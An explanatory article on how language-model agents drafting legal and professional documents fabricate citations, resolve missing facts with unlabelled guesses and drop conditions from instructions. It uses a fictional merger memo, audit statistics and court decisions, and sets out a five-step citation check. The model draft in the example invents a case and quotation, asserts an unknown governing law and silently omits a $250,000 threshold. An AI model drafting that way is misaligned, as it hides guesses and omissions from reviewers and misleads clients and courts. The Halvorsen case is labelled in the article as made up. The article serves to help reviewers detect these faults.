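# Fabricated citations, hidden blanks and dropped conditions in professional documents drafted by language models

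## What a draft should tell the person who reviews it

Professionals now use language models to draft briefs, contracts, due-diligence memos, consulting reports and regulatory disclosures from instructions and a set of source files. The drafts usually read well, and some of their worst faults don't show in the text. This makes it hard for a reviewer to decide whether a document is finished. A draft may cite a source that does not exist or does not support the claim. It may supply a fact that nobody gave the model and present the guess as known. It may also leave out a condition in the instructions, such as a dollar limit.

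### One passage, drafted twice

In a fictional transaction, a manufacturer wants to buy a company called Calder Instruments. The buyer's law firm has access to the data room, the shared folder where the seller has put Calder's contracts, and has an agent do the drafting. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools to open files, search and edit before it delivers a result. A survey, *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), contrasts this with a standalone model, which can draw only on what it learned in training. An agent can look up statutes, cases and contracts in outside databases and go over its work in several rounds.

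The firm asks for summaries of 40 contracts, a warranty clause, a disclosure schedule and a memo to the buyer. In the warranty, the seller promises that certain statements about the business are true, and the schedule is the list that accompanies that promise. Permanent Equity's *Material Contracts* explains that the seller lists the contracts that matter and must reimburse the buyer for losses if the information is false or misleading.

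The firm wants only contracts worth more than $250,000 a year on the schedule. That figure is a materiality threshold, a stated size or importance below which nobody has to disclose, warrant or act on a matter. Thresholds vary considerably between deals, and the sample wording in Law Insider's *Common use of Material Contracts Clause in Contracts* includes one of $25,000 a year for payments and one of $100,000 for borrowing. The firm also warns that nobody yet knows which state's law governs one of the 40 contracts, a software licence from a supplier called Orrin. It asks for authority on whether the purchase would count as an assignment of that licence, meaning a transfer to somebody else. An authority is a case, statute, standard, study or contract clause that a document relies on to support a claim.

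The last two points are connected. The licence forbids assignment without Orrin's consent, and the buyer plans a reverse triangular merger. The buyer will set up a new subsidiary and merge it into Calder, which will survive as a company the buyer owns. Gallardo (2013), in *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions*, reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery held that such a merger is not an assignment by operation of law, because the surviving company keeps what it already had. But a federal court in California had reached the opposite conclusion about a software licence in 1991, and a federal court applying New Jersey law cited that decision in 2012 when it, too, found an assignment. The answer may therefore depend on which law governs the licence, and nobody has that information.

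A careful junior lawyer might deliver this:

> **Contract 17, Orrin software licence.** Clause 12.3 bars Calder from assigning the licence "by operation of law or otherwise" without Orrin's written consent. [Governing law not known: the copy in the data room stops at page 11, before the general clauses.] If [Delaware] law governs, the merger should not need Orrin's consent: *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*, 62 A.3d 62 (Del. Ch. 2013). Under New Jersey law it may well need it: *DBA Distribution Services v. All Source Freight Solutions*, 2012 WL 845929 (D.N.J. Mar. 13, 2012).
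>
> Draft warranty: "Schedule 4 lists every contract under which the Company pays or receives more than $250,000 a year."
>
> [*Note to reviewer: please ask the seller for the rest of the licence. I have measured the $250,000 by payments in the last financial year, when Calder paid Orrin $310,000. Is that the measure you want?*]

A model might deliver this:

> **Contract 17, Orrin software licence.** Clause 12.3 bars Calder from assigning the licence "by operation of law or otherwise" without Orrin's written consent. Delaware law governs the licence and does not require the licensor's consent to a merger that the licensee survives. *Halvorsen Systems, Inc. v. Tarrant Labs, LLC* (Del. Ch. Mar. 4, 2016) ("a licensee that survives a merger has assigned nothing"). The draft warranty reads, "Schedule 4 lists every contract to which the Company is a party."

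The second version is shorter and easier to read, and a busy partner might well prefer it. But the *Halvorsen* case and the quotation from it are made up, and nobody told the agent that Delaware law governs. The warranty also omits the $250,000 threshold, so it now promises a list of every contract Calder has, however small. The passage is awkward to review because its statement of Delaware law is roughly right, so a lawyer who knows the field would agree with it. The junior's citation to *Meso Scale*, by contrast, is real. National Law Review's *Anti-Assignment Provisions and Reverse Triangular Mergers* gives the same volume and page, and anyone can read the decision.

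### What brackets and notes are for

The junior's first bracket is a placeholder, a visible mark that a fact or decision is still missing. An open item is any fact, decision or check still outstanding when a draft is delivered, whether or not the draft marks it. The governing law is an open item in both versions, but only the junior's has a placeholder for it.

Legislative drafters have more detailed conventions than most for marking unsettled text, because they write rules for policies that other people decide. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, puts tentative words in italics and square brackets inside the provision itself, as in the heading "Validity of [contracts]" (OPC, 2026). The brackets may mean that the drafter has asked a question elsewhere, that the policy is unsettled, or only that a cross-reference will probably change. In separate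 notes under a provision, drafters ask the instructing department questions, such as whether a subsection should refer to the Minister or the Secretary. Because the notes have a fixed style, the office's software can find and remove them before the text becomes final. Draft instruments carry a warning on the front page that they are not for signature.

Under this arrangement, the drafter chooses the words and the instructor supplies the facts and decisions they depend on. OPC's starting position is that instructors should answer the drafter's questions and leave the text of the provisions alone. But its guidance adds that they must examine the whole draft, not only respond to the notes. The drafter writes notes only where they have doubts, and they may not have doubted a sentence that is wrong.

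The British government's *Legislative drafting* (2026) includes the full instructions, draft clause and drafter's covering note for a fictional law on fizzy pineapple drinks. The instructions have eight numbered paragraphs, the clause has seven subsections, and the covering note has 22 paragraphs. Much of the note lists the drafter's assumptions. For example, the drafter assumes the law should cover only people selling in the course of a business, asks whether that is right, and adds, "I have drafted on that basis for now."

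The instructions there also contain a threshold, which exempts any business with a turnover under £1 million from the duty to report sales. The drafter puts the figure in the clause and explains in a note how the clause measures turnover. It counts only the turnover of the business that sells the drinks, so a large company with a small drinks trade might escape the duty, and the drafter asks whether that is intended. The drafter also points out that the test uses turnover in the same year as the sales, so a business cannot know in January whether the duty applies to it. A reviewer would not see either problem in the subsection itself, which is a single sentence.

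In the same note, the drafter also explains that the clause leaves out part of the instructions. They called for both the number of drinks sold and the volume, but the clause requires only the volume because it is unclear whether, for example, a two-litre bottle counts as one drink. Leaving out part of an instruction can be good drafting, provided the drafter tells the person who gave it. Here, the department can ask for the number back in one email.

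Engineers have a similar rule. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* recommends a best estimate marked "To Be Resolved" over a bare "To Be Determined", as long as the estimate comes with its rationale, the work needed to settle it, the person responsible and a deadline. It also calls for a complete list of these items to be kept with the requirements, and for assumptions to be confirmed before the document becomes the baseline for later work. The junior's bracket gives the reason for the gap and the note gives the remedy, but by NASA's standard they should also say who will write to the seller and by when.

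For a memo, the most useful guide may be *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. *Analytic Standards* requires analysts to distinguish source information, assumptions and judgments. They must state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information, and explain what follows if it is wrong. In the Orrin passage, the wording of clause 12.3 is source information, that Delaware law applies is an assumption, and "no consent needed" is a judgment based on both. The language model's version states all three with the same confidence. The junior's version keeps them separate and shows what changes if New Jersey law applies instead.

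Some brackets in a draft contain drafting notes from a publisher's template. Thomson Reuters' *About standard documents and clauses* describes such notes as explaining the purpose of a clause, how to adapt it and what each side may want to negotiate. The notes are useful, but they were written before the deal and do not show what is missing from it.

Leftover brackets should not reach the signed document, because a court may give them meaning. In *Imperial Chemical Industries v Merit Merrell Technology*, an English case of 2015, the parties left terms in square brackets in the final version of a construction contract. According to Jackson (2016), *Contract details*, the judge refused to ignore the brackets. He treated them as deliberate and read them to mean that the bracketed body would nominate an adjudicator only if the contract documents named no other, and they did name another. So somebody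 must clear every bracket before signature. Deleting the bracket and keeping the guess makes the page look just as clean, but the only proper way to clear a bracket is to get the answer.

### Errors and undisclosed errors

An error is undisclosed if the draft gives the reader no reason to check it. Suppose the missing pages of the Orrin licence turn up and specify New Jersey law. Both drafts assumed Delaware law, so both need correcting. The junior's draft takes a few minutes to correct, because the bracket marks the assumption and the next sentence already gives the alternative. The other draft makes the same guess without a label, so somebody has to find the error first, which takes longer than correcting it.

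Suppose each of the 40 summaries states six facts from its contract, 240 in all. A reviewer who suspects that one of them is an unmarked guess, and takes two minutes to check each fact against its source, may need eight hours to find it, whereas reading the junior's bracket takes a few seconds.

An unlabelled guess is a fault even when it is right. Delaware law may turn out to govern the licence, but a reader of the model's version would not have asked for the missing pages and would have advised the buyer on a point nobody had checked.

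However, a drafter can bracket only the gaps it notices, and a model may produce a false case name in the same way as a true one, with nothing to distinguish the two. *How AI introduces errors into your documents* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes this as a problem of provenance. A lawyer who found a case and copied out the quotation knew where the words came from. When a model supplies them, that knowledge is lost, but the page looks the same. A draft therefore has to tell the reader where to check each citation, by giving a page, a clause number or a database reference.

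The pineapple example shows how well this works. Its covering note cites paragraph 6 of the instructions for the turnover test, which is in paragraph 7, and paragraph 5 for the penalty, which is in paragraph 6. The drafter did not flag these errors, presumably because it did not notice them, but a reader who follows the references will catch both in under a minute.

Without a label or a reference, the reviewer has to go outside the draft, and each fault sends the reviewer to a different place.

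| What is wrong | What the page shows | What the reviewer must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation: the source does not exist | A case name, court and date in the usual form | A case-law database |
| Misattributed citation: the source is real but does not contain the quotation or support the claim | A real case, which a search will find | The text of the decision |
| Silently resolved placeholder: the model filled a blank with a guess, or wrote around it, without telling the reader | A plain statement that Delaware law governs | The licence, and the instruction that listed its governing law as unknown |
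| Dropped condition: a limit in the instructions never reached the text | A complete, grammatical warranty | The instructions |

The last row is the easiest to overlook because there is no suspicious sentence to start from. A due-diligence article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, gives a hypothetical equivalent in contract review. A tool flags 47 clauses that a change of owner would trigger, but three of them are invented, and it misses two real ones in side letters. Checking all 47 would expose the three invented clauses but not the two missing ones.

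How often a reviewer gets a label depends partly on the model. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models through 86 everyday tasks, three times each, with a simulated user who could answer questions, and had another model classify how each agent behaved. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions when information was missing, though the smaller ones were exceptions. Qwen's and Google's models often filled the gap without asking or saying so, and were also more likely to change a requirement silently when the user's requirements conflicted. The tasks were things like planning a trip, so the ranking may not carry over to legal drafting, but unstated assumptions can do similar harm there. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller without a car books a room because of an itinerary planned around driving.

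It is worth instructing the agent to behave differently, but Song and colleagues give some reason not to rely on that. They told two of Google's Gemma models to adopt whichever way of handling missing information each used least. In the larger model, that behaviour rose from 1.6% of cases to 11.6%. In the smaller, it stayed at 1.6%, although the same model followed an instruction to use decorative symbols 96.5% of the time. Both models are fairly small, and a stronger one may comply more readily. Asking a model about its habits is also a poor substitute for checking its output. Across 14 models and all the habits in the study, the behaviour a model reported as typical matched its most common one only about half the time.

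In the study, knowing how clearly an agent identified its sources reduced the uncertainty about how it handled missing information by only 1.4%. A memo with a citation after every sentence may therefore still contain a made-up governing law.

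## Why language models invent citations, and how often

The *Halvorsen* citation in the Calder memo has everything a reader expects in a citation to a Delaware case. It names two companies, abbreviates the court in the usual way, gives a date and includes a short quotation that sounds like a judge. A model can write all of this without any such case in its training text, because it can learn how citations look without learning which sources exist, and their appearance is much easier to learn.

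### How a false citation takes shape

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next, then picks one, usually one of the most likely. Suppose it has just written that Delaware law does not require consent to the merger. Legal writing often cites a case after such a sentence, so the model starts a citation. It writes one company's name, "v.", and another company's name, then a court and a year that suit the topic. If one suitable case appeared many times in the training text, the most likely tokens will probably spell out that case. If none did, the same calculation still rates some tokens as more likely than others, and they spell out a case that doesn't exist.

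In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. A model can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to a rare word, but birthdays follow no rule, so a model that has not retained somebody's birthday cannot work it out. They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only learned to continue text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate draws on an old statistical result that the number of facts appearing exactly once indicates how many are missing altogether. A case's volume and page number are as arbitrary as a birthday, since nobody could work out from the parties that *Meso Scale* begins on page 62 of volume 62.

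A small experiment fits this account. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computing topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 were real papers with some details wrong, and 17 did not exist. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appeared in the training text. The more citations a paper had, the closer the model's reference was to the true record, and above about 1,200 citations the two matched almost word for word. The model got titles and first authors right at much lower citation counts than journals, volumes and page numbers.

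That threshold is imprecise because it comes from one model and 100 references, and it shouldn't be assumed to hold for law. But by the same reasoning, a model should recall a leading Supreme Court case much more reliably than an unreported decision like *DBA Distribution*, and lawyers with narrow questions often need unreported decisions.

When a model has only weakly memorized several sources, it may combine them. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis and got one entitled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. No such paper exists. The journal, some of the authors and the opening words of the title are real, but they come from different publications. The model sometimes confused even highly cited papers when their titles and authors overlapped. This is a concern in law,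 where many unrelated cases share a party's name.

A reference can also be half right. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, looked at references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was correct in only 51.7%. Typically the model had the first author right and invented the others. (Niimi found that GPT-4.1 had hardly learned years at all. Computing papers often circulate for a year or more before a conference prints them, which may explain the difference.)

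A well-known author's name does not show that a reference is real, either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, studied apparently nonexistent references in scientific papers. The real scholars named in these references had published, on average, 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. Prominent names appear often in training text, so a model readily attaches them to titles on their subject.

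Models also tend to agree when they recall a real source, but their invented references vary. Topaz and colleagues took 50 of their test passages from published papers that had contained a fabricated reference at that point. The models almost never reproduced the published fake. They generally invented a new one instead, so a list of known fakes would catch very little. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that when at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time.

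### Why the model does not leave a blank

The junior lawyer who could not find the governing law put a bracket in the draft. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess instead partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points more on average than "I don't know", and a model that always guesses will outscore an equally capable one that admits doubt. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

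Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right, *p*, is above some threshold, *t*, a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. This is much closer to a lawyer's position, because a blank takes a few minutes to deal with, while an invented case may lose the client's trust and bring a sanction.

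The same pressure exists in the later stages of training, when developers reward the answers that people prefer. Niimi, summarising earlier work, writes that this training penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed replies. Allowing the model to leave blanks may not remove this pressure. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave any field empty if it was unsure, but 85 of the 100 references still contained errors or did not exist.

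Naser also tested prompts that didn't ask for sources. Ten models each answered 303 questions, and the study's software recognised no references in the 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that the prompt induces fabrication, which is not an intrinsic tendency of the models. Leaving out the request is little help to a law firm drafting a brief, because a brief needs authorities.

Some models now decline to give a reference. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 turned down 52.1% of requests, saying it could not supply reliable details. It invented references in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate in the test, but in 21.3% of those where it did answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, had an overall rate of 13.0%, only slightly higher. It also named a real paper in at least 77% of its responses, against at most 38% for Opus. A developer whose tests count only right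 answers would therefore have little reason to encourage caution, even though a blank is better than a fake reference in a document that somebody will sign.

### What search fixes and what it leaves

An agent with a search tool can avoid this problem. It writes a query, and the tool adds the text of the documents it finds to the text the model is continuing. If a database has just returned *Meso Scale* with its volume and page, the model will most likely copy that citation, so it no longer depends on having seen the case often in training.

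The agent may still skip the search on a particular point, or compose a reference when it should copy one. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten systems with search and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted an address as invented if the archive had never saved a page there. By this measure, every dead address from four OpenAI models with search was invented. For OpenAI's deep research agent, which consults many pages to write a long report, 65% of the dead addresses had once worked. The four models seem to have made up their dead addresses, while the deep research agent probably took most of its dead addresses from an outdated search index.

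Search does much less to ensure that a source supports the claim it is cited for. An agent could find *Meso Scale*, cite it correctly and conclude that Calder's merger needs no consent, even though the decision is about Delaware law and New Jersey law may govern the licence. Looking up the case would not reveal the mistake.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured failures of this kind in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from online forums to ten models with search and collected the pages the answers cited. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each citing sentence with the page it cited. It also classified the subject and the type of source, so that a personal blog would not count as support for a medical answer.

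### Error rates in recent audits

Topaz et al., Naser, Rao et al., and Seo et al. measured different failures in different tasks. None ran the same model on the same task with and without search, so the gap between the rows below is only a rough guide to the effect of search.

| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models without search, each asked to fill in a missing reference in 69 biomedical passages; 24,518 responses | 55.4% of responses named a paper that could not be found; 10.2% to 98.4% by model |
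| Naser | 10 models without search, asked for references in four academic fields; 69,557 references | 11.4% to 56.8% invented, by model |
| Rao and colleagues | 10 models and agents with search, given 100 research questions; about 23,000 web addresses | 3.0% to 13.3% invented, by model |
| Seo and colleagues | 10 models with search, given 11,200 forum questions; 761,495 citations to pages that exist | 30.6% distorted the page; 27.1% relied on an unsuitable type of source |

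The 55.4% average in the first row is of little use for choosing a tool because it combines leading models with very small ones. For the five models released in 2026, the average was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of complete accuracy, getting every detail right in 54.6% of its responses. When a developer had supplied models of different sizes, the smallest always produced the fewest references to real papers. This matters to a firm whose drafting system sends routine work to a small, cheap model.

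The test was also harder than ordinary drafting. The original reference was real in 19 of the 69 passages and fabricated in the other 50. For those 50, there may have been no paper that quite fitted the gap, but the prompt still required a complete reference.

Naser's figures are probably a little high, since a web check of 75 references that the study had classed as invented found that eight were real. A newer model is not necessarily better. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8% of its references, while its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, invented 48.8%. Every model also did worse when Naser asked for recent work than for foundational work, and the paper puts the rates at 74.1% and 55.0%. Both are well above the 41.7% that its overall totals imply, perhaps because they cover only some of the prompts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The direction also makes sense, because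 training text contains fewer mentions of a recent source, and none of a source that appeared after training ended.

In a 2023 study of earlier models, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Zhao and colleagues give fabrication rates of 19.9% to 91.4% for experiments between 2023 and 2025.

Invention rates are much lower with search, but long reports contain so many links that some may still be invented. Google's deep research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent cited 41 and invented 3.5%, or between one and two per report. Rao and colleagues pool the two and report a rate of 10.7% for deep research agents, against 4.8% for simpler models with search, but Google's agent accounts for most of that difference. All ten systems are now old. When the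 researchers gave three newer models a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the addresses in the final answers were dead.

An archive can miss a real page, so some of the addresses counted as invented may once have existed. A working link also doesn't show that the page supports the sentence citing it. In the study by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42.3%. For a Claude Haiku model, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. In most of the misrepresentations, the page contained no support for the sentence at all. A reviewer who reads the cited passage has a good chance of noticing this, but can't notice it just by checking that the link opens.

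Those percentages rely on ratings by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed well with human raters on a sample. The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited web addresses. The questions came from the public and ranged from programming to personal finance and law, so the results may not hold for an agent that works from a closed set of contracts.

The figure lawyers quote most for tools that search legal databases is 17% to 33%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributes it to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who tested versions from 2024. They counted wrong answers and answers that the cited source did not support, as well as invented cases. The figure therefore covers more than fabricated citations and does not measure current products.

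### Court decisions and corrected reports

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known count of AI fabrications outside the laboratory. His database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use remained an allegation. It does not cover false citations that no court wrote about. On 12 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

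Vaquill counted 885 US entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. Most do not identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, so buying a specialist product does not remove the risk.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that a company called LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors by type. LawDistrict found that 53% were cases that did not exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. The real share of misdescriptions is probably higher, because a clerk can establish in a minute that a case is missing from the database but has to read the opinion to discover that a filing misdescribes it.

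Consulting firms and governments have had similar trouble. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report for which it was paying Deloitte A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic work that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. The corrected version disclosed that a generative AI system had been used. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, which implies that the removed references had not been supporting them.

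In November 2025 *The Independent*, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in another Deloitte report, a health workforce plan that had cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte's Canadian firm stood by the recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. Earlier that year the White House reissued a report on children's health after the news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. A White House spokeswoman attributed the problem to formatting. In each case an outsider looked up the references, and nobody knows how many similar reports have not been checked this way.

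Counts like these cannot show what share of AI-drafted documents contain a false citation. The number of recorded cases is the number of documents drafted with AI, multiplied by the share that contain a false citation, multiplied by the share of those that somebody catches and records. Only the number of recorded cases is public. For example, the database has 587 US entries involving lawyers, which we can treat as one document each. If lawyers had filed a million AI-assisted documents and one faulty document in ten had led to an entry, 5,870 documents would have been faulty, or 0.6%. If they had filed 100,000 and one faulty document in a hundred had led to an entry, the rate would be 59%. These assumptions are made up, but both sets are consistent with the database.

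Trends in the number of reported cases are also hard to interpret. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of court cases with AI errors fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. In Canada, however, the number rose. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate database counted 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026. The worldwide fall may mean that more people are checking their citations, that judges have stopped writing about a mistake that no longer surprises them, or that some recent decisions have not yet been counted.

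### Invented references in published papers

Estimates are better for scientific papers, because researchers can check every reference in a large set of papers, including those that nobody has complained about. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Some references match no database for ordinary reasons, such as a garbled title, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law).

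The researchers estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 false references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. They cannot tell which individual references are false, or prove that a model wrote them. But papers with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which suggests that language models are a major cause.

These rates are far below those in the audits, presumably because most references still come from people or search tools, and because authors catch some of the false ones. Even so, the share of papers with at least one false reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the archive. The rise would have been larger if errors fell independently. SSRN papers have about 64 references each, so if 1.91% of references were false, about 70% of papers would contain at least one (1 − 0.9809^64). The errors must therefore cluster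 in some papers, although few papers consist mostly of them. Assuming independence when converting a rate per reference into a rate per document will probably overstate the rate per document.

In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked every paper from four computing conferences in 2021 and 2025, and followed up each doubtful reference by hand. In the 2021 papers, they found no reference whose title was missing from the place it cited. In the 2025 papers, they found 38, spread across 13 of 353 papers (3.7%). Some of the 38 referred to real papers under a reworded title. For the others, the researchers could find no similar paper. No author had acknowledged using AI to produce citations, and the researchers accept that they cannot prove anyone did.

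They expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve, because they tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce one and failed. The results from Topaz and colleagues suggest that this expectation is premature for models without search. Even if invented references did disappear, the remaining errors would be harder to spot. Besides invented papers, the 2025 proceedings cited real papers with mostly the wrong authors.

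Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through expert review to journal publication, and 85.3% of the false references were still in the published papers.

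## How to check a citation

Expert reviewers let most of those false references through, presumably because they were judging the science and did not look the references up. Looking one up takes about a minute, but it answers only the first of five questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it the source that the citation names?
3. Does the quotation appear in it?
4. Does it support the sentence?
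5. Is it still good law, or still current?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. A clerk or a program can answer the first two from a database. The third requires the text of the source, and the last two require someone who understands the subject. If a citation fails at any point, the checker can stop, find a replacement and start again at the first question.

### What each step catches and misses

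A reader can check whether a case exists by searching a case-law database for the parties' names and then, separately, for the volume and page. For a study, the reader can search for the title or follow the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for each paper. These searches catch *Halvorsen*, which no database contains, but they miss every misuse of a real source. They also produce false alarms, because no database is complete. *DBA Distribution*, the New Jersey decision in the junior lawyer's draft, has a Westlaw number but no volume and page in a printed series, so a search of free websites might not find it. It is therefore reasonable to call a source invented only when several databases that should contain it do not.

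The second step is to compare what is at the cited location with what the draft claims is there. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark case, Judge Failla describes a brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC" at 908 F.3d 49 and 44 F. Supp. 3d 1. Both locations exist, but the first is a page in an appeal against a criminal conviction, and the second is a decision about a federal rule on pet stores. Someone who checked only that the numbers led to a real opinion could have approved the citation. The lawyer had meant to cite a decision of New York's highest court, in which a firm called Himmelstein, McConnell sued Matthew Bender & Co.

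For academic sources, checking the first author, journal and year is usually enough to catch a switched paper, though it will not catch a wrong page number or a missing co-author. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the rest of each reference. When a model got the author wrong, it also got the journal or conference wrong 77% of the time.

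The third step is to search the source for the quoted words. In *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, a Louisiana injury case, Judge Edwards (2026) lists the quotations in one brief that failed this test. One had "policy" where the opinion has "purpose", and another had "tortfeasor" where the opinion has "defendant". Others did not appear in the cited opinions. Searching for four or five distinctive words is more reliable than searching for the whole sentence, which can fail because of a line break or an omission. The search won't show whether a genuine quotation is misleading, for example because it comes from a dissent or from the court's summary of an argument that it goes on to reject.

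False quotations may now deserve more attention than false cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, a federal appeal, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) writes that fabrications now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. Her court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. The brief attributed 15 of the quotations to court decisions and one to the opposing party's brief. To catch all 16, a checker would have needed the papers in the case as well as a legal database.

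The fourth step requires reading the cited source. The brief in *Fletcher* cited a decision as reversing a sanction when it had affirmed one. The brief in *Brooks* cited a case called *Tompkins v. Cyr* for a rule about evidence of earlier settlements and verdicts, but the opinion mentions neither, and the cited page is about sanctions. Both citations name real cases and would pass a database search. A practical method is to put the draft's sentence next to the passage that should support it and compare their conditions. For the Orrin licence, this comparison would show that *Meso Scale* helps only if Delaware law governs.

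Checking a citation requires reading the source itself, not just what other people wrote about it. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* said he checked some unreported cases by finding other cases that cited them. Failla accepts that this is part of careful research but says a lawyer must also read the cited case.

For the last step, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and marks those that overruled or criticised it. For a statute, the checker looks for the version in force on the relevant date, and for a contract clause, any later amendment or side letter. A study may have a correction, a retraction or a newer version. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists out-of-date advice among the faults recorded in Charlotin's database of court decisions. Lawyers still need to interpret a citator's warning, because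 a later court may have rejected a part of the decision that the draft does not use.

All five steps start from the citations in the draft, so none is designed to find an authority that the draft should have cited but did not. Even if somebody replaced *Halvorsen* with *Meso Scale*, the language model's passage on the Orrin licence would still mislead the buyer, because it would omit the decisions that went the other way. A citator may reveal some of those decisions, but only if they cite the case in the draft.

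### What counts as fabricated

In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (2026), Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined a New York lawyer $2,500 for citing nonexistent cases in two briefs. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his definition. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could locate the case by name, or if the case was not where the lawyer said it was and had nothing to do with her point.

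He did not count three other kinds of mistake as fabrication: a wrong volume or page for a real case that supports the point, a wrong name on an otherwise correct citation, and a complete mischaracterisation of the holding (what the court decided) in a case on the right topic. He called the last kind "grossly misleading" and said it might deserve sanctions.

Different citation errors need different remedies. Correcting a wrong page number takes a minute and leaves the argument unchanged. If a case does not exist, someone must find a real authority or delete the sentence. If a real case holds the opposite of what the draft claims, the argument may be wrong, and so may the advice based on it. That could do more harm than an invented case that states the law correctly, as *Halvorsen* roughly does. A reviewer who is told that a draft has "no fabricated citations" should therefore ask whether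 anyone has read the cited sources.

Gorenstein's definition also deals with the common excuse that the cited case exists. When a co-defendant's lawyer reported the false *Himmelstein* citation, the lawyer in *Flycatcher* produced a real case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC* in his defense. His citation would still count as fabricated under Gorenstein's definition, because the real case is in a different volume from the one he cited and concerns federal credit-reporting law, while the brief was discussing a New York statute.

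Software may use a different threshold for flagging a reference. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, 1,372 of the 2,793 references had something wrong or missing, but 895 of those had only one or two faulty details. Just 14 had three or more details taken from a different source. A checker that flagged every discrepancy would have flagged about half of the references, very few of which pointed to the wrong paper. For this reason, *CiteAudit* (2026), which introduces a test set for citation checkers, separates invented references from incomplete details and minor typing errors.

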